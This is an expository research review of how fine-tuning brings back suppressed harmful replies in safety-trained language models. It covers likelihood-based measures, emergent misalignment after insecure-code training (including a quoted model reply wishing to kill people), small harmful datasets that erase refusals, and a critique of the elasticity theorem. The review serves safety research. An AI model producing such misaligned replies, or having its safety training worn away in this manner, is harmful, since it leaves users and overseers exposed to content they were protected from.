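# How suppressed harmful responses regain probability when a safety-trained language model is fine-tuned again

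## Harmful-response likelihood and ways to measure its return

A large language model is a neural network that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A chat program builds a reply by picking tokens one after another from those probabilities. Companies put chat models through safety training before releasing them, so that the models usually refuse requests such as help with fraud. Safety training makes harmful replies less probable but not impossible, and further training on new data can make them more probable again, sometimes even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

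Fine-tuning is further training of a model, and the rise in harmful replies it causes in a safety-trained model is called a rebound. The explanation for the rebound is disputed. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to revert to the distribution they had after pretraining, a tendency it calls elasticity. But a model might instead learn harmful text afresh from the new data. It takes careful measurement to distinguish the two, because many studies score the replies a model produces, while few examine the probabilities from which those replies are sampled.

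### How training moves the probabilities

Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, and those data include harmful writing.

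Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with the answer the developers want. For a harmful prompt, that answer is a refusal. The harmful reply doesn't appear in this data, so its probability falls only because the refusal becomes more likely and the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one.

Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from a frozen reference copy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do both jobs. For a preferred reply a and a dispreferred reply b, the DPO loss is

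loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, q the probability under the reference model (normally the SFT model), and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss holds the model near its reference. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model takes over the work of the explicit constraint on drift.

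This loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the refusal becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a harmful reply by 60 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.7) and that of the refusal by 5. The difference grows by 55, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.004. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the refusal's probability "likelihood displacement". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the refusals in the pairs to other replies that complied.

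The model that comes out of these stages, before any later fine-tuning, is the aligned model.

### The log-probability of a fixed text

A language model gives a whole reply the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log p(reply | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

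Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so the total for a reply is negative and falls as the reply gets longer. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.25, totals about −139 nats, or a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰. Any particular paragraph is very improbable, including the one the model actually writes, so a total this low doesn't mean that the model is unlikely to give that kind of reply.

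Harmful-response likelihood is the log-probability a model assigns to a fixed harmful text after a given prompt, either summed or averaged over the tokens. Computing it takes one forward pass, with no sampling and no judge. The sum gives the log-probability of the whole text, while the average is better for comparing texts of different lengths.

### The recovered fraction

Say that a base model gives some harmful text −80 nats, the aligned model gives it −140, and the same model after later fine-tuning gives it −95. Safety training took away 60 nats and the later training gave back 45. The recovered fraction is

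R = (later − aligned) / (base − aligned) = (−95 + 140) / (−80 + 140) = 45/60 = 0.75

so that 0 stands for the aligned model and 1 for the base model. For a single text it makes no difference whether one sums or averages over tokens, since the length cancels. It does matter over a collection, where summed values let the longest texts dominate. R also turns erratic on texts that safety training barely moved, because the denominator is then close to zero.

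A response can regain most of its lost log-probability and still be far less probable than it was before safety training. The text in the example has regained three quarters of the loss, but it is still 15 nats below its base value, which makes it about 3 million times less probable than before safety training.

A model that only lost its safety training would stop at R = 1. Values above 1 therefore point to new learning, as do gains that appear only on texts resembling the new training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports average log-probabilities for three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model, on 400 samples of code with security holes. The averages were −49.73 for the base model, −105.37 for the instruction-tuned version, and −18.27 for that version after more fine-tuning on such code, which puts R at about 1.57. The fine-tuned model had clearly learned the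 kind of code it trained on. On a set of toxic answers, which are quite unlike the code, R is about 1.10, and on a second toxic set it is about 0.90. These values fit a return to the base model much better, but they don't prove one, since new learning could happen to produce a similar likelihood.

Instruction tuning can also lower the probability of harmless text. Giordani scored answers from Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and replies. Their log-probability was −95.26 under the base model and −123.90 under the instruction-tuned model, which is 30% more negative, compared with 37% for the first toxic set. After the insecure-code training, the Alpaca answers also rose past their base value, to −81.89. Much of the fall on harmful text may therefore have had nothing to do with harm. Instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer ways of saying things, so text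 the model didn't write becomes less likely whatever its content. A study that aims to measure safety specifically needs harmless control texts of similar length and style, and should count only the change that the controls don't share.

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers is a useful control because it keeps the mechanics of training but removes the new content. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used this control, repeated each run with five random seeds, and measured judged harmfulness rather than likelihood. Harmfulness scores were much lower than after training on harmless answers written by people, so the newness of the data seems to matter more than the act of updating the weights.

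### Three meanings of speed

Much of the argument about elasticity concerns the speed of the rebound. Ji and colleagues report that the more safe examples a model has trained on, the quicker its safety score drops under reverse fine-tuning (training on data of the opposite kind). But "quicker" has several meanings, which can lead to different conclusions even in a very simple case.

Suppose the gap between a text's current log-probability and its base value shrinks as g₀·exp(−t/50), where g₀ is the initial gap and t is the number of training steps. Suppose also that one aligned model starts with a gap of 20 nats and another with a gap of 40.

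| Measure of speed | Gap of 20 nats | Gap of 40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Initial slope (nats per step) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Half-time (steps until half the gap is gone) | about 35 | about 35 |
| Threshold time (steps until 2 nats remain) | about 115 | about 150 |

The more strongly suppressed response returns twice as fast when measured by slope, equally fast when measured by half-time, and later when measured by the time its gap takes to shrink to 2 nats. Yet the two models follow the same law with the same constant. The larger gap shrinks to 20 nats, where the smaller one started, at about step 35, and then follows the smaller one's path exactly, 35 steps behind. The choice of threshold also matters, because both models take 115 steps if the threshold is 90% recovery instead of a fixed 2 nats.

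Published work uses all of these meanings. Ji and colleagues' finding is about slope, which they read from curves of classifier and cost-model scores on sampled replies, not from likelihoods. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), a paper on making models forget chosen data, uses a measure close to the half-time. This "relearning convergence delay" is based on a bound under which the remaining excess loss shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a single bowl-shaped minimum, but the loss of a large neural network does not have this shape.

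Relearning time usually means the number of training steps a suppressed output takes to regain a threshold probability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured it in transformers pretrained on an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned the networks on text that used only half of the grammar's rules, then trained them again on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules' share of the output, originally 0.5, first returned to 0.45. They therefore measured a rate in generated text rather than the likelihood of a fixed text. Relearning time grew as fine-tuning went on. It began to grow while probes still found the network's internal representations of the deleted rules intact, because there was more suppression to undo.

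Luo and colleagues also timed the same network learning the grammar from random starting weights. After the rules had vanished from the output but before their representations decayed, the upper three of the four levels of rules came back faster than a fresh network learned them. The bottom level came back more slowly, because a fresh network learns it within very few steps and has no suppression to overcome. They ran this comparison with one random seed. The time to reach a threshold therefore depends on both how far the output has to rise and how easily it rises, and these must be separated before speed can be used to infer the depth of the original change.

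One way to do that is to start every run from the same value. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) compared how fast models regain safe behaviour by starting from checkpoints whose scores matched the pretrained baseline as closely as possible. In the example above, matching the two models at a gap of 20 nats would show that they behave alike. Step counts also depend on the training settings. In the grammar experiments, the time to suppress a rule varied inversely with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so step counts from studies with different learning rates can't be compared directly.

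### Why likelihood and behaviour come apart

The text whose log-probability rose from −140 to −95 nats became more than 10¹⁹ times as probable, but its chance of appearing in any one reply is still about 10⁻⁴¹, too low for anyone ever to see it. The base model would never produce that exact text either. Base models produce harmful replies only because there are astronomically many possible ones and their tiny probabilities add up.

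Behavioural tests estimate the total probability of harmful replies. Huang and colleagues formalise this with an alignment score, defined as the summed probability of all aligned replies, averaged over prompts. They estimate it by sampling replies and having a judge model classify them. The total may barely change even when a particular harmful reply becomes much more likely, and it can also change when that reply's probability stays the same.

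Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compared three measures for questions about dangerous substances: the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a telling keyword in that sentence given the words before it, and the share of sampled replies that contain useful instructions. The probability of the specific sentence takes little compute to calculate, but it may not reflect the real chance of getting useful instructions. Sampling comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it takes the most compute.

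Testing a model with one reply per query can miss most of the queries it would sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to several safety-trained models. When they took one reply per query, choosing the most probable token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama at 1.6% on single replies but reached 63.9% with repeated sampling, a difference the single-reply test did not detect. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-probability would rise by 4.6 nats, but a test with one reply per query would almost certainly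 record no change.

Behaviour can also change sharply while the likelihood of a whole text recovers only a little. Suppose the opening word, a compliant "Sure", accounts for −10 of the aligned model's −140 nats, and later training raises that word's probability to 0.9 without changing the rest. The text gains about 9.9 nats and R is only 0.16, yet nine in ten replies now start by agreeing. *GradShield* (2026) reports a similar shift, tracking the most probable first word of replies to harmful prompts during fine-tuning on 100 examples. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that word was at first "I", the usual start of a refusal, on every prompt, and "Sure" then rose steeply.

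Refusal rates don't measure harm directly, because many replies that don't refuse are of little use to someone with bad intentions. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both an attack success rate, which is the share of replies to harmful prompts that contain no refusal phrase, and a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 given by a judge model. After one fine-tuning run on 1,000 examples, 94% of replies had no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness rating was 2.47.

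The same researchers measured the likelihood of one fixed refusal sentence. They reworded harmless prompts to make refusal more probable. The aligned model showed no detectable refusal on 658 of the reworded prompts, yet for 99.7% of these the refusal sentence was more probable than under the original wording. The high percentage is unsurprising because the researchers had searched for rewordings with this effect, but it confirms that the probability of refusal can change while the refusal rate stays at zero.

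Crude scoring can make a model look safer after fine-tuning has removed its refusals. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a harm score that counts listed keywords. A polite refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scored 30, while a dangerous answer that avoided the listed words would score 0.

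## Direct measurements of harmful-text probability before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether later fine-tuning returns a model to its base distribution, researchers need to score the same harmful texts under the base, aligned and fine-tuned models. Very few have done this, though Giordani did for one family of models and nine sets of texts. Most related work covers only two of the three models, or scores refusals or pairs of replies instead of the harmful text.

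### Nine sets of texts under three versions of one model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also starts to behave badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned chat models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave toxic and harmful replies in ordinary conversation. To explain this, Giordani hypothesised that the code training had worn away the earlier alignment and let the base model's behaviour come back, rather than creating new behaviour.

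In the one example shown in the paper's main text, a user asks the model to make a wish, and the fixed reply is a wish to kill people who are dangerous to it. Giordani computed the log-probability of each token in this reply under the base, instruction-tuned and insecure-code versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The instruction-tuned model's probabilities fell as the reply became more unethical, while the other two models gave the text similar, higher probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model favoured continuations such as "help" and "provide". The other two spread their probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

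A single reply is weak evidence, but an appendix gives the mean log-probability of 400 texts from each of nine datasets, with each text's log-probability summed over its tokens. The table below shows the recovered fraction R, calculated from those means. The last column applies the same formula to entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

| Texts | Base | Instruction-tuned | After insecure code | R | Entropy recovered |
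|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (harmful) | −49.73 | −105.37 | −18.27 | 1.57 | 0.29 |
| Toxic (harmful) | −171.16 | −235.32 | −164.65 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Toxic QA (harmful) | −626.83 | −711.71 | −635.58 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Implicit Toxic (harmful) | −115.21 | −187.11 | −100.85 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| Anthropic conversations (harmful) | −403.91 | −556.55 | −375.53 | 1.19 | 0.28 |
| Code Alpaca (harmless) | −57.82 | −91.09 | −39.33 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
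| TruthfulQA (harmless) | −43.06 | −77.49 | −33.92 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | −95.26 | −123.90 | −81.89 | 1.47 | 0.31 |
| Alpaca Reward (harmless) | −137.27 | −183.88 | −124.33 | 1.28 | 0.36 |

The first and third models also resemble each other beyond the displayed example. The third model was trained on the insecure code, and on the other four harmful sets R is between 0.90 and 1.20.

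But Giordani points out that the pattern is much the same on harmless text. On TruthfulQA, a set of short factual answers, instruction tuning made the log-probability 80% more negative, a larger relative fall than on any harmful set except the insecure code. Every harmless set also recovered more, with a higher R than any of the four harmful sets without code. If the code training had mainly undone a suppression of harmful content, the harmful texts should have recovered more.

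The entropy figures are evidence against a full reversion to the base model. A full reversion would have restored all the entropy that instruction tuning removed, but the third model recovered only 25% to 44% of it. The third model gives most of these texts more probability than the base model does, while its predictions remain almost as narrow as the instruction-tuned model's. Part of the change could still be a return toward the base model, combined with new learning.

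Another possible explanation is that training on thousands of answers from another source loosens the instruction-tuned model's preference for its own phrasing and makes nearly any answer more probable, harmful or not. Models like some that Betley and colleagues trained could test this. Those models were trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that asked for it for educational purposes, and they did not become misaligned. If such a model raised the probability of the nine sets of texts by a similar amount, the increase would have little to do with misalignment. Giordani compared the loss and gradient signals from the two kinds of prompt, but reports no log-probabilities for a model trained on the educational version. The nine sets also contain no refusals, so the results don't show whether harmful replies became more probable relative to refusals.

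Behavioural evidence also shows that a model can come to resemble an unaligned one without returning to its own pretraining distribution. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in what it contained about AI. After post-training, the model with extra material about well-behaved AI and one with filtered data gave the fewest misaligned answers. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on each of three narrow datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. All four became misaligned on every dataset, and their answers were comparably extreme. If narrow fine-tuning mainly returned models to their pretraining distributions, the two with more benign pretraining should have given milder answers. However, the three datasets teach bad advice directly, which may have outweighed any difference that pretraining made.

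### Harmful loss during fine-tuning

When the loss on a fixed set of harmful texts falls, the texts are becoming more probable. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) plotted this loss while fine-tuning a version of Llama2-7B that they had aligned by supervised training on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They fine-tuned it either on purely harmful data or on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. At intervals they measured the loss on the harmful examples used in fine-tuning and on other harmful examples that the model had not seen in that stage.

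Training on harmful data lowered both losses substantially, while training on SST2 raised them slightly. The share of sampled replies that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose steadily with harmful training and hardly changed with SST2. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 fine-tuning examples, the classifier flagged 1.3% of replies to unseen harmful prompts when all the examples came from SST2, and 33.7% when a tenth were harmful.

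The loss on unseen examples rules out simple memorisation of the training texts, but not new learning, because the unseen examples came from the same collection. A model that learns the style of that collection will assign higher probability to all the texts in it, whatever remains from pretraining. The curves also begin at the aligned model and include no value for the pretrained Llama2-7B, so R can't be computed. They show that harmful-response likelihood rebounds under fine-tuning on harmful data, but the rebound could be a return of suppressed responses, new learning or both.

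The SST2 curves show that further training doesn't always make harmful text more probable. The form of the data probably explains much of the contrast with Giordani's third model, which gained on all nine sets. SST2 answers are labels, and learning to produce labels should have little effect on how a model writes whole replies. The SST2 results are therefore weak evidence about harmless data made of full answers.

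A second comparison in the same paper bears on whether stronger initial suppression protects a model. Huang and colleagues compared an ordinarily aligned model with one aligned using Booster, a method they designed to slow the later fall in harmful loss. The Booster model started with a lower harmful loss, meaning it gave harmful texts more probability than the ordinary model did. The researchers then fine-tuned both models for 2,000 steps on data that were 10% harmful. The Booster model's harmful loss declined slowly, while the ordinary model's dropped steeply and finished well below it, so the ordinary model ended up giving harmful texts more probability.

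The models' behaviour matched their final losses, not their initial ones. After fine-tuning with 10% harmful data, the classifier flagged 8.3% of the Booster model's replies as harmful and 33.7% of the ordinary model's. After fine-tuning on SST2 alone, the rates were similar, at 1.9% and 1.3%. A low initial likelihood of harmful responses therefore did not predict lasting suppression. But this comparison covers only two models, trained with different objectives, so it can't establish a general link between strong suppression and a fast return of harmful responses.

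### Refusal openings

Much of the effect of safety training is in the first few tokens of a reply, and several groups have measured how likely a model is to begin its reply in a particular way. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction-tuned versions of five models that can write code: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.2. They listed 22 phrases that open a refusal. For each harmful request, they computed the probability that the reply would begin with each complete phrase, then added the 22 probabilities.

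Across the models, the probability of a refusal opening was between 0.52 and 0.92 before the later fine-tuning, and between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it fell from 0.86 to 0.05. A judge model also rated sampled replies to separate sets of requests for malicious code. The share it rated harmful, averaged over the models and sets, rose from 52% to 95%.

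The fall in refusal openings is a real change in likelihood, but it doesn't measure the probability of harmful text. The probability lost by refusals must go to other replies, and the 22 phrases don't show which ones. Some of it could go to evasive, off-topic or useless replies.

Even if harmful replies receive their full share of the probability that refusal openings lose, each one gains very little. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability of starting with anything other than a listed refusal rose from 0.14 to 0.95, a factor of 6.8. If every reply that doesn't start with a refusal becomes more likely by this factor, and the probabilities of its later tokens stay the same, it gains log 6.8, or about 1.9 nats. In Giordani's results for a larger Qwen model, instruction tuning lowered the log-probability of texts in the Toxic set by an average of 64 nats. A gain of 1.9 nats would put R at 0.03.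 A particular harmful text could gain more if safety training had lowered the probability of its opening especially far, but most of its tokens come after the opening, and their probabilities need measuring too.

Harmful content can also return while the reply still opens with a refusal. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a different set of 300 examples, this time of harmful coding answers, and sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely the reply was to begin with a refusal.

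| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Replies that began as a refusal and turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Harmful content appeared in 83 of the replies to the 110 requests, even though the initial refusal probability was at least 0.3 for every request. Measuring only the openings would therefore have made this model look fairly safe. The two fine-tuning sets were the same size and both restored harmful behaviour, but only the first is known to have nearly eliminated the refusal opening.

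The first-word measure in *GradShield* is rougher, because "I" can also begin a helpful answer and because the share of prompts on which "I" ranks first stays at 100% until another word overtakes it, even if its probability has fallen. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 85% before any fine-tuning, and it also fell steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single harmful example, a score based on the opening word dropped sharply. The score stayed fairly stable when they used a single benign example instead.

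A longer fixed text gives a fuller picture of what happens to the safe reply. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) defines safety degradation for each prompt as

change = log p(safe reply | prompt) before fine-tuning − log p(safe reply | prompt) after fine-tuning

with the log-probability summed over the whole reply. Subtracting the two values removes differences between texts that are easy or hard to predict in the first place. A positive change means that this safe reply has become less probable, but the model may have moved to a differently worded refusal. Scoring the safe side, in whole or in part, can't replace scoring the harmful side.

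### Rejected responses after preference training

In models aligned with DPO, the rejected replies in the preference pairs are a known set of suppressed texts. The loss tends to act more strongly on them than on the chosen replies, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes to the logarithms in the loss. Cutting a rejected reply's probability from 1% to 0.01% widens the log-probability gap between the two replies by 4.6 nats, while raising a chosen reply's probability from 50% to 99% widens it by only 0.7.

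The log-probability of rejected harmful replies is therefore an obvious thing to track through later fine-tuning, but no published study appears to have done so. The closest work tracks the difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected replies, which can change when either one changes.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages. The first stage used up to 9,000 pairs in which the preferred reply was the less harmful one, and the second used the same number of pairs in which the preferred reply was the more helpful one. After each stage they scored 1,000 unseen pairs from the harmlessness data. Their reward margin is the quantity inside the DPO loss, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected replies. They used the starting model as the reference and set β to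 0.3.

The researchers measured the harmlessness margin on two public datasets after each training stage, and the second stage moved it in opposite directions. On HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 0.925 after the first stage to 0.707 after the second. Dividing by β gives a fall from 3.1 to 2.4 nats, so the helpfulness training in the second stage undid about 24% of the first stage's effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, the margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93, or from 47 to 56 nats. Individual pairs moved in both directions on each dataset. Measured by a margin averaged over tokens, 47.5% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 71.8% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs moved further toward the chosen reply during the second stage, although the HH-RLHF mean moved slightly the other way.

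Both results are changes in the margin between chosen and rejected replies, so they don't show whether the rejected replies became more probable. The margin on HH-RLHF could have fallen by 0.7 nats because the rejected replies became more probable or because the chosen ones became less probable. A rebound is also possible on PKU-SafeRLHF, since the margin would have grown by the same 9.5 nats if the log-probability of the rejected replies had risen by 5 nats and that of the chosen ones by 14.5. The starting model was instruction-tuned and already had safety training, so the margins describe only the preference that the new DPO stage added. Detecting any return toward the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B would require a comparison with that model.

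Ordinary supervised fine-tuning after DPO is closer to how people adapt released models. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this order in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, using Pythia-1B and Llama3-8B. They applied DPO on human preference pairs, then fine-tuned on general instructions with answers from GPT-4. The DPO loss on the preference pairs rose again during the second stage. With Pythia-1B, the final models favored the second objective even when the DPO stage was five times as long.

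Fernando and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that on some datasets training in sequence leaves a fixed gap to the best compromise between the two objectives, however long training continues. The proof doesn't establish how common such datasets are. The measured loss rises whenever the margin between chosen and rejected replies shrinks, so it has the same ambiguity as Bhandari and colleagues' margins. The pairs cover helpfulness as well as harm, and many of the rejected replies are presumably just worse answers.

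Whether a rejected reply is harmful depends on how the researchers built the pairs. Razin and colleagues found that DPO could lower refusal rates in experiments where the models generated the candidate replies themselves. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected reply were refusals. The rejected replies in that dataset were therefore mostly refusals, and a rise in their probability could be good for safety.

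Scores on fixed pairs can also completely fail to predict behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes attempts to use DPO to teach refusal to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. In one attempt, the training metrics showed that the model had learned to favour the chosen reply in almost every pair, but when it wrote its own replies, it refused none of 16 unseen harmful prompts. The paper argues that the metric compares two complete sequences, while the model's behaviour depends on which first token it picks, and that the tendency to comply was too strong for a small dataset to overcome. Sixteen prompts is a small test, but zero refusals leaves little doubt that the training had failed.

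The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. Bhandari and colleagues' method already computes separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected replies before subtracting one from the other, so they could report both values at every stage without any new training. To calculate R for the rejected harmful replies, they would also need to score those replies under the pretrained model and score harmless control texts at every stage.

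## The elasticity theorem and a check of its reasoning

Much of the case for a return to the base model rests on theory, because there are so few direct measurements. Ji and colleagues argue mathematically that fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned from its alignment data far more than what it learned in pretraining, because the alignment dataset is so much smaller. Their paper won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and other researchers now cite it to explain why safety training is fragile.

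The theorem's central ratio holds under its assumptions, for a simpler reason than the proof gives. But the direction of the change depends on what the new data contain, and under the proof's assumptions it is the opposite of what the theorem states. The theorem also describes a model fitted to all its data at once, which is not how developers align language models.

### Prediction as compression

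A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard method of lossless compression, uses a model's predictions to encode a text with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. More probable texts therefore get shorter codes. In the earlier example, safety training lowered the log-probability of a harmful text from −80 nats to −140, so storing that text would take about 115 bits with the base model and 202 with the aligned one. Code length is log-probability with the sign reversed and the unit changed, so minimising the training loss also minimises the average code length of the training data.

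Ji and colleagues use this equivalence to replace the neural network with an idealised compressor. They write every text as a string of 0s and 1s and arrange the dataset as a "token tree", in which each branching point leads to a 0, a 1 or the end of the text. Each path from the root to an end point is one complete text. The end point's weight is that text's share of the dataset, and they treat training as learning these weights.

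No finite model can learn an infinitely deep tree, so the theorem assumes that a model learns the top d layers perfectly, with a larger d for a larger model. The compressor prunes the tree to those layers and assigns each remaining path a Huffman code, which gives the most common paths the shortest codes. It splits longer texts into segments of length d and codes every segment with the same tree, regardless of the text before it.

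This simplification leaves out generalization between similar responses. Two refusals that differ by one word have separate weights, and training on one gives the compressor no information about the other. Training order also has no effect, because the weights for several datasets together are the averages of the separate trees' weights, in proportion to the size of each dataset. This pooled model treats a fine-tuning example exactly like additional pretraining text.

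The compression rate on a dataset is the code length divided by the original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues subtract log M, where M is the number of end points in the dataset's pruned tree, and call the result the normalized compression rate. A smaller value means better compression. Because log M is constant for each dataset, subtracting it doesn't affect how the rate changes when new data arrive.

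### The claimed ratio and the springs

The theorem involves three datasets. D1 is large and stands for pretraining, D2 is small and stands for alignment, and D3 is smaller still and stands for later fine-tuning, which the paper calls a perturbation. Let k be the size of D1 divided by the size of D2, and l the size of D3 divided by the size of D2. When k is very large and l is close to zero, the theorem states that, as l grows,

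change in rate on D2 ≈ −k × (change in rate on D1)

with the rate falling on D1 and rising on D2. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data improved. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning undermining alignment disproportionately, "potentially by orders of magnitude".

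These quantities are likelihoods averaged over whole datasets, so the theorem doesn't directly concern refusal rates or judged harm. It doesn't give the likelihood of harmful responses either, since a higher rate on D2 only means that its safe answers have become less probable.

For the proof, Ji and colleagues assume that the weights in each tree follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts have very large weights and most have small ones. They use the same parameters for every dataset. They also treat the datasets' weights as independent, so how common a text is in pretraining doesn't help predict how common it is in the alignment data.

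They offer two comparisons to make the result intuitive. In one, a planner who wants to maximise a region's output gives resources to the metropolis before the villages. The other is the source of the word "elasticity". When two springs are joined end to end and pulled, the same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less:

force = stiffness 1 × stretch 1 = stiffness 2 × stretch 2

In the spring analogy, dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and stretch corresponds to the change in the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model and each dataset. A large dataset therefore acts like a stiff spring and stretches much less than a small one.

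The spring comparison captures little beyond the inverse proportion. Springs joined end to end both get longer, whereas in the theorem one rate rises and the other falls. Ji and colleagues match the two cases by taking absolute values. A stretched spring also returns to its rest length once the load is gone, but a fine-tuned model doesn't drift back toward its base distribution when training stops. The theorem has no equivalent of the spring's restoring force because it only compares the sizes of two changes while new data are being added.

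### What one more item does to a pool

The derivation in this part is not from Ji and colleagues' paper. It uses their pooled model but makes no assumption about the shape of the weights.

Suppose the pool contains N items, and write p(x) for the share of the pool made up of text x. Write p_j(x) for the share of dataset j made up of the same text. The average code length of dataset j, in nats, is

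L_j = −Σ p_j(x) · log p(x)

where the sum runs over all texts. Adding one item's worth of D3 changes each share p(x) by about (p₃(x) − p(x))/N. It therefore changes log p(x) by about (p₃(x)/p(x) − 1)/N. Averaging this over dataset j and reversing the sign gives

change in L_j ≈ ( 1 − Σ p_j(x) · p₃(x) / p(x) ) / N

The sum measures the overlap between dataset j and the new data, giving extra weight to texts that are rare in the pool. Dataset j gets shorter codes when the sum is greater than 1 and longer codes when it is less than 1.

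Now suppose that every text in D3 already occurs in D1 or D2. A pooled distribution is, by construction, the one that minimises the total code length of D1 and D2 together. At a minimum, a tiny change has no first-order effect on the total, so one dataset must lose as many nats as the other gains. If D1 has n₁ items and D2 has n₂, then

n₁ · (change in L₁) + n₂ · (change in L₂) = 0

and the change per item in D2 is −n₁/n₂ times the change in D1, which is −k. This is the theorem's ratio. It needs no Pareto distribution and no springs, because it only reflects the same total spread over few items in one dataset and many in the other.

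But which dataset gains depends on which one overlaps more with the new data, so the argument alone doesn't determine it. If D3 shares no text with either dataset, both sums are zero, so both code lengths rise by the same amount, 1/N, and the factor of k disappears.

A small example has 1,000 pretraining items (90% harmful answers, 10% refusals) and 10 alignment items (10% harmful answers, 90% refusals). The combined pool holds 901 harmful answers and 109 refusals, and k is 100. The table gives the change in average code length, in nats, when one more item is added to the pool. The film review resembles nothing in either dataset.

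| Item added | Alignment data | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | +0.00088 | −0.0000087 |
| Refusal | −0.0072 | +0.000076 |
| Film review | +0.00099 | +0.00099 |

As the theorem describes, adding the harmful answer worsens the fit to the alignment data about 100 times as much as it improves the fit to the pretraining data. But adding the refusal produces a similar ratio in the other direction, and its effect on the alignment data is about eight times as large as the harmful answer's, because refusals are scarce in this pool. If small datasets are easy to disturb, then, they are also easy to reinforce, and a developer could take the theorem as a reason to mix a few refusals into every later dataset rather than as a reason for pessimism.

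The film review worsens the fit to the alignment data slightly more than the harmful answer does, but it leaves the odds of a harmful answer against a refusal at exactly 901 to 109. This is because harmful answers and refusals both lose a little probability to film reviews, in the same proportion.

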